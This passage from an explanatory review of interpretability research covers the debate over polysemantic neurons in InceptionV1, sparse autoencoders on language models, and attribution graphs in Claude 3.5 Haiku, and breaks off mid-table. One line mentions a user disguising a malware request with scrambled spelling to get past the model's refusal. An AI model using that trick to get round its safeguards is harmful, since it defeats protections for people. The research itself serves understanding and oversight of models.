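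Both accounts still depend on the assumption that the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. Olah and colleagues had judged this to be true of neuron 4e:55 by looking at pictures.

### Cammarata's second look at the two examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this judgement was wrong. He calls the paper a working hypothesis. Its argument starts with InceptionV1 but also covers language models.

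He now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that the things that excite the neuron include foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

Cammarata blames the older form of feature visualization for the mistake. According to Leiphone, he argues that it reached high activations through shortcuts. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so its pictures included whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. His new version keeps the optimisation close to the way real photographs activate the network. He also looks at what inhibits a neuron most, which he calls its negative pole. The ReLU in InceptionV1 hides that pole from later layers, but it still helps show what the neuron's weights measure.

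The flames and water jets are good evidence for a V shape, because an arbitrary mixture of cat faces and car fronts wouldn't be expected to include them. A V shape is a less obvious description of furry legs, though, and someone who looks at a mixed set of pictures for long enough can often think of a shape that fits. The circuits group had the same problem with curves and addressed it by drawing them. Plain drawings of Vs, gradually rounded at the point, would test 4e:55 in a similar way.

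Cammarata's argument about the car circuit is stronger. He writes that "nothing reads that combination", referring to the car signal among the dog neurons. In the invented example, the network would have A, B and C but no later neuron that computes max(0, A + B + C − 2). Leiphone reports that his team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and remove parts of it. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front has this property, and so does a dog looking at the photographer. The signal then continues to later neurons for cars and to others for dogs.

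On this account, the circuit is an ordinary step in recognising an object. Olah and colleagues had been convinced that the mixing was deliberate because the mixed4c car neuron was pure. That purity no longer needs a special explanation, since a network can combine a car detector with other detectors to represent a property they share.

It is hard to prove that nothing reads a combination, because each neuron in InceptionV1 has many small weights whose joint effect the circuits group could not determine, and a faint readout could be spread across them. But the 2020 account depends on such a readout and did not identify one, so the evidence for this circuit favours the newer interpretation.

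Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit the group published and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. The lack of other examples matters a good deal for the history, because a single circuit had supported a general theory about how networks store features. It is less useful for judging whether other such circuits exist, because the number found also depends on how hard people have looked.

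### A modernised InceptionV1

Cammarata attributes the illegibility of the later layers to problems in the architecture rather than superposition, and says weak visualization tools made those problems look worse. He trained a version of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable. Leiphone puts the earlier estimate for the original's last layer at about 5%, and reports a figure above 99% for ConvNeXt, a more recent image network.

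A shortage of neurons does not easily explain the difference between the two networks. The improved network has no more room for features than the old one and learns from the same photographs, so if a shortage forced the old one to mix features, the new one should mix them too. However, the last layer is not where a shortage is most likely, since InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. It was therefore already hard to attribute the original's illegible last layer to a lack of space, which supports Cammarata's view that its training had gone wrong. But clean neurons in the last layer are weaker evidence about layers that need many more features than they have neurons.

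Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the small versions, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for particular kinds. He concludes that a network short of neurons makes its categories coarser rather than packing unrelated things together.

Leiphone reports that, in a harsher test of the same idea, Cammarata cut layer mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for separate orientations, and two others responded to many kinds of circle.

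The toy model predicts sharing only for rare features, and curves are common, so this result is weaker evidence against superposition than the same result for rare features would be. Detector 3b:379 alone fires on about 11% of image patches, though usually weakly, and a neuron for curves of every orientation would fire on more. When features are common and dimensions are very few, the toy model keeps the most important features and drops the rest. Rare objects in a later layer would be a better test, and the networks of different sizes come closer to providing one.

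Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing during training, then to related things, then to things related to those. In one of Leiphone's examples, a neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata says that when he retrained the original architecture and tracked its least interpretable neurons, they too had spread to related things.

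Researchers can check the growth history, so this account does more than reinterpret pictures. But a chain of loose associations can connect almost any two things, so the account needs tests it could fail. One test would be to predict from a neuron's early behaviour which offshoots it will grow. Another would be to compare the account's chains with those people construct between randomly chosen pairs of images.

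The account also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. If a later neuron uses the rapeseed neuron only on pictures of broccoli, the weight between them still has several possible meanings, even if the rapeseed neuron's history makes sense. Weights become easier to interpret only if later layers treat everything the neuron responds to as one thing. Cammarata argues that they do in the car circuit, because facing the camera is a single property. Someone would have to check whether the same is true of a neuron that responds to both rapeseed and broccoli.

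### Evidence from other studies of vision

The strongest published evidence on the other side predates the essay. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether newer image networks were easier to understand. They showed people a set of images that strongly activate a unit and a set that hardly activate it, then asked them which of two new images would activate the unit more. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest seemed to be harder.

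Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither larger networks nor larger datasets improved interpretability, and Cammarata likewise found his networks about equally legible over a wide range of sizes. They disagree about architecture, because Cammarata holds that changes made to help deep layers learn have also made those layers more interpretable.

Some of this conflict may come from what each side measured. The 2023 study compared networks that differed in many ways, including their training data, whereas Cammarata changed the architecture and held data and size constant, which better isolates the effect of architecture. The 2023 study's task also measured how predictable a unit is, not whether it has one meaning, and a polysemantic unit can be quite predictable. If the example images for 4e:55 include both cat faces and car fronts, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of a car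 without seeing any connection between the two.

The study has the advantage of a fixed task and participants with no stake in the answer, whereas the 99–100% figure depends on judging neurons "easily interpretable". Such judgements can be generous. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their annotators saw patterns even in random directions in BERT. The same check on random directions in the modernised InceptionV1 would show how far to trust the 99–100% figure. Testing both versions of the network on the 2023 task would settle more of the dispute than further examples could.

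The original network's early layers provide more evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders there, found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with fewer meanings. Cammarata's poor-architecture explanation mainly concerns late layers, so it doesn't account for these neurons. According to Leiphone, he replies that the directions found by sparse autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the neurons they are meant to disentangle.

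The published replies to his essay mostly address other questions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, gives three. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds Nanda's complaint that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

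None of these replies disputes what Cammarata says about 4e:55 or the car circuit. Two more detailed posts from late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) and *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), are about transformers. Hilton's objection could be correct even if every neuron in InceptionV1 had one meaning, because knowing what the neurons detect is necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a network works. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

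## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and on InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues had suggested either training models to avoid polysemantic neurons or unfolding the neurons after training. Anthropic tried both approaches on language models, years before Cammarata questioned whether superposition was the problem. The researchers began with training because they expected superposition to be easier to prevent than to undo.

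### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the totals of all the neurons in the layer. A ReLU treats each neuron separately, but the softmax makes neurons compete. Totals of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). If one neuron has a total of 4 and the other three have 0, the 4 survives almost intact, whereas four totals of 1 shrink to 1/4 each. A feature that occupies a single neuron therefore keeps its strength and a feature spread over many neurons loses it, which gives training a reason to line features up with neurons.

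By itself, this change made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard spread, recovered the lost performance.

Three of the researchers then judged neurons from models with and without the new activation function, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. Many of the newly interpretable neurons were in the early layers, where the team had made almost no progress before. One fires on "die" only when the word is German. In a 64-layer model the share rose only from 33% to 42%, and the team did not know why.

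They also suspected that the LayerNorm was hiding other features. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature gives four of them an input of 1 each and the other four 0. SoLU shrinks the four 1s to 0.18, but the LayerNorm then produces the same output as if they had stayed at 1. Someone who inspects the neurons before the LayerNorm sees almost nothing, while the rest of the model receives the feature at full size. In an informal, unblinded check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

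Performance fell when features had to fit single neurons and recovered when they could spread across several, which Elhage and colleagues took as circumstantial evidence for superposition. The LayerNorm may also have helped by making training more stable, the original reason for adding it. The team later lost confidence in their rating method because a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations can have several at weaker ones.

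*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why Anthropic gave up on this approach. The researchers went further than SoLU and trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. A language model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty, but in the other three it can do no better than give each remaining token a probability of ⅓. Its average loss is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the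 model can give the correct token a probability of ½ in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Language models are trained on this loss rather than on squared error, which doesn't necessarily have the same effect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unfolding leaves the trained model as it is and describes its activations in other terms. Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, which they called perhaps the simplest language model that nobody deeply understood. They recorded the activations of its neurons and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. If x is the list of 512 activations at one token, the autoencoder computes

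f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f contains the activations of the learned features. Each column of W_d has length 1 and is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

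An invented layer of two neurons shows how this can separate more features than there are neurons. Suppose the model represents three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder has learned these directions and the following encoder, with b_d = 0:

| Learned feature | Direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | max(0, 2.5x₁ − 1.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | max(0, 5x₂ − 4) |
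| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) |

When the neurons' activations are (0.6, 0.8), the three formulas give 0, 0 and 1, so only feature 3 is active. Combining 0.6 of feature 1 with 0.8 of feature 2 would reconstruct the same point, but the penalty would be 1.4λ instead of λ. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate only feature 1 and only feature 2, respectively. However, the autoencoder can easily miss weak features. If feature 3 occurs at half strength, the input is (0.3, 0.4) and all three formulas give 0, so feature 3 is missing from the reconstruction.

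Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion of these activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one for each neuron, to 131,072, and they focused on one with 4,096. During training they repeatedly reset features that had stopped firing, aiming each at an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on less than one token in a million. They excluded both groups from their later analysis.

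The team avoided more powerful algorithms for this kind of problem partly because they might extract features that the transformer itself cannot access. An autoencoder has roughly the same structure as an MLP layer, so the transformer should be able to access any feature the autoencoder can recover.

With this method, researchers still define a feature as a direction, as they did in 2020, but no longer look for it in single neurons. The method also makes the term "feature" ambiguous. In *Zoom In*, a feature was something a network represents, whereas a learned feature is whatever direction helps to minimise the loss above, so researchers still have to show that the model uses it.

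### From Arabic script to Arabic predictions

Feature 3450 in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. In a random sample of text, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired on those five instead.

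To find the feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the output weights of the MLP layer and by the unembedding. This gives the amount by which the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. Most tokens are near zero, but a separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of characters is far above them. Elhage and colleagues had applied the same path expansion to neurons, and here a learned direction replaces the neuron. The calculation is this simple because only a normalization step comes between the model's single MLP layer and the output.

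The researchers then subtracted the feature's contribution, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting the full stop. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally follow with more numbers. When they held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script instead. These tests are good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations and had no information about their effects.

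Nobody would have found this feature by inspecting neurons one at a time. The neuron whose activity best matches it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Only one of the 512 neurons has any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in a single example. The feature's direction has sizeable components on at least 27 neurons. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a similar feature.

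The team chose Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64-encoded text because software can recognise these by their characters. Most features are harder to test because software can't easily decide, for example, whether a passage is about fantasy games.

### Ratings and reconstruction error

To judge more typical features, one author scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The score covered how specific an interpretation was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effects on the output. His examples came from the whole range of activations, which addresses the weakness of the SoLU ratings. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. When Claude used descriptions of features to predict which tokens they promote, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for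 neurons and 50% for guessing.

One rater's judgments are weak evidence for such a large difference, although Claude's results point the same way. A more serious worry is that annotators can see patterns even in random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Bricken and colleagues ran a related check by shuffling the transformer's weights and training an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features each fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The structure they had found therefore came from what the transformer had learned, not just from patterns in its training text. But they did not compare their dictionary with one made of random directions in the intact model.

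The researchers also measured how much the dictionary leaves out. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the model's loss 21% as much as deleting the layer does. By this measure, the 4,096 features account for 79% of what the layer does, and one version of the largest dictionary accounts for 94.5%. They warned against taking such figures at face value, because each further percentage point may require many more features, and the figures include the contribution of features that nobody can interpret.

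### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often has several features where a smaller one has a single feature, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features has one base64 feature, the dictionary of 4,096 has three, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit feature predicts almost the same next tokens as the letter feature, but gives little weight to digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit standing alone is never followed by another. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the text it fired on and found ordinary readable characters. Nobody had expected a one-layer model to distinguish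 kinds of base64, so the method can evidently find things that its users were not looking for.

Other features are less clearly discoveries about the model. One large dictionary has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The model may represent these separately, because "the" in a physics text calls for more specific predictions than the effects of "the" and physics would give if simply added. But the sparsity penalty also favours such combined features. If "the" and physics have perpendicular directions and both are active at 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate features but 1.41λ for a single feature that points along their sum and reconstructs the same activations. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for "the" in physics even if the model represents the two parts independently.

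Splitting also happens to neurons, so the penalty is not its only cause. Elhage and colleagues had found a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small SoLU model, and neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. Cammarata describes much the same pattern for cars in small and large versions of InceptionV1.

Bricken and colleagues guessed that an unlimited dictionary would reveal a final set of true features, which smaller dictionaries summarise coarsely. They also allowed that there may be no correct number of features, for instance if some features form continuous families. That would be a problem for the periodic table of features that the circuits group had imagined, because its list of elements would depend on the size of the dictionary.

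### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a much larger, commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized product. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has no neurons of its own to interpret, and it is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute.

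On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in the largest.

One feature in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Strictly speaking, the feature is a direction in the residual stream, though Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, written for the general public, describes it as a specific combination of neurons.

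*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had already found that features are less specific at weaker activations, where this one responds to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They had also argued that strong activations have the most influence on the model. That is a reasonable basis for predicting behaviour, but a name taken from the strongest examples still misdescribes the feature's usual activity. The circuits group had met the same problem with neuron 3b:379, which is weakly active far more often than strongly active.

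Holding a feature at ten times its maximum also shows only what happens far outside the normal range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes gentler tests. In one, John says he wants to be alone and the model must say how he feels. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and found that the two contributing most to "sad" rather than "happy" were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. This is better evidence about how Claude normally works, because the features were at their ordinary strength.

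The larger dictionaries split features as before. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it occurs in the text. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

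Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### Filling the gaps among the curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, where the problem had first come up. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers that the circuits group had understood best, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph.

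Gorton's dictionary for mixed3b contains features that match the ten known curve detectors, and others for several orientations that those detectors miss. To test the features, Gorton drew synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, as the circuits group had done. The additional features responded to curves at orientations where no single neuron had. On this interpretation, the network already had the missing detectors but spread each one over several neurons.

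The double-curve neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder accounted for it mainly with two ordinary curve detectors and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the extent of the split depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The synthetic curves are stronger evidence because the penalty does not determine the response to a drawing.

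Other neurons also split into separate features. The circuits group could not categorise neuron 44 in the second layer, but Gorton's autoencoder divided its activity among features for brightness changes in various directions, colour contrasts, and striped patterns. Neuron 3b:376, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these as examples and does not estimate how common such cases are.

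To save computation, Gorton had trained autoencoders on only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch best suited to it. A later experiment on all branches of mixed3b together showed that this was wrong. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, and the most concentrated had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the error affects the main result less, but autoencoders trained on a single branch miss features that cross branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of features spread across layers.

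### Comparisons with simpler baselines

Much of the case for learned features rests on good scores for reconstruction and interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an autoencoder could get such scores without finding the right features.

The first experiment used 3,200 invented features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Four recent kinds of autoencoder were trained on the sums of the active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. None of the four uses the simple penalty from *Towards Monosemanticity*,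 so the result isn't a direct test of the earlier dictionaries. But it does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

The baselines for real language models restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In the most successful one, every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In Gemma 2 2B, these baselines nearly matched full autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for edits such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

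A feature restricted to a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still move a long way towards something meaningful. It can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance of one autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Only the test with single features still failed to separate random directions from learned ones, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match any given concept by chance.

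The learned directions therefore contribute something, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not passing judgement on the method. Their criticism applies less to the Arabic feature, which is supported by detailed tests of that one feature and its effects, than to averages over thousands of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features, so a dictionary's good performance does not establish that it is the correct one.

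*AxBench* (2025) made a more practical comparison, based on steering. Models had to work a given concept into their answers, and simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the benchmark had understated how well autoencoders can steer. By selecting and labelling features better, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. But their selection procedure is supervised, so someone has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. That suits steering, but it would not have led anyone to the feature for readable text hidden in base64.

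## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers features to study in large language models, but a circuit also needs connections between features. The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had only one layer, so its features could only affect the output. Features in a deeper model also act through features in later layers. There is often an MLP layer between two such features, and because it is nonlinear, no fixed weight can describe their connection.

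*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by replacing the MLP layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same team used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It therefore stands in for the whole layer, including the nonlinear function. Transcoder features connect to one another only through the residual stream, where outputs are added up, and the attention heads.

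Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. The team also trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model.

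The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the ordinary one. But if the model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the shorter path leaves that process out. Ameisen and colleagues point to such a case, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the ordinary transcoders but not in the cross-layer graph.

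### The replacement model

Researchers can run a language model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. In the 18-layer model, this replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement on half of them is respectable given that every MLP layer was replaced, but it is too low to make the replacement a reliable guide to any one answer. The transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though it used more features per token (235 against 88).

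Errors in the replacement model also build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues corrected the model separately for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and normalization scaling factors, and held both fixed. They also added an error term to each predicted MLP output so that it matched the original. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

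As in the work of Elhage and colleagues, freezing the attention patterns makes the influence of one feature on another linear.

### How to calculate an edge

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on the prompt, the embeddings of its tokens, the errors of the transcoder, and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the output of s to the input of t, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of this construction to Dunefsky and colleagues, who worked with ordinary transcoders.

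In an invented example, feature s has an activation of 2 at the word "Dallas" and adds (1, 0, 1) to the stream for each unit of activation. Feature t sits at a later word and has input weights of (0.5, 2, 1). The stream at one position does not feed into the stream at another, so the influence has to pass through a head. Suppose the head's attention from the later word to "Dallas" is 0.4, and its output-value matrix turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0.5). The route has a weight of

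0.4 × (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1

and the edge is 2 × 1 = 2. If the other edges into t are 1.5 and −0.5, its total is 3, and t is active if this exceeds its threshold. On another prompt the same head might have an attention of 0.1, which would reduce the edge to 0.5 although no weight in the model has changed.

The attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The team's software keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group features by hand if they play the same role on the prompt, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

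### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, by identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised something close to the whole sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both contribute to a group that promotes "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

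The graph describes the replacement model, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested it by changing activations in the original model. The tests inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led the model to give completions that were not capitals. The two paths are thus largely separate, as the graph predicts.

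The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and identified the features for California in it. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California partway through the computation should not have produced California's capital. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

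The team held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. In *Circuit Tracing*, the team also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes the tests good evidence that a connection exists, but weaker evidence of how strong it is in normal use.

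### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attribution graphs can show researchers that their expectations were wrong. Asked to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, whereas the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found features for planned words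 in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

The frozen attention patterns cause many of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why a head attended there. Elhage and colleagues had explained this in 2021 with a previous-token head and an induction head, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph might count as a regression. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

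Other prompts are too unusual for the transcoder. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model wrongly answers a question about someone it doesn't know, the explanation may be that a feature was inactive when it should have fired.

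Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they disturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The two models diverged more with each further layer.

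Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with public weights. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

*Zoom In* defined a circuit as a subgraph of the original network. An attribution graph differs from that in nearly every respect.

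| | Circuit in InceptionV1 | Attribution graph in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
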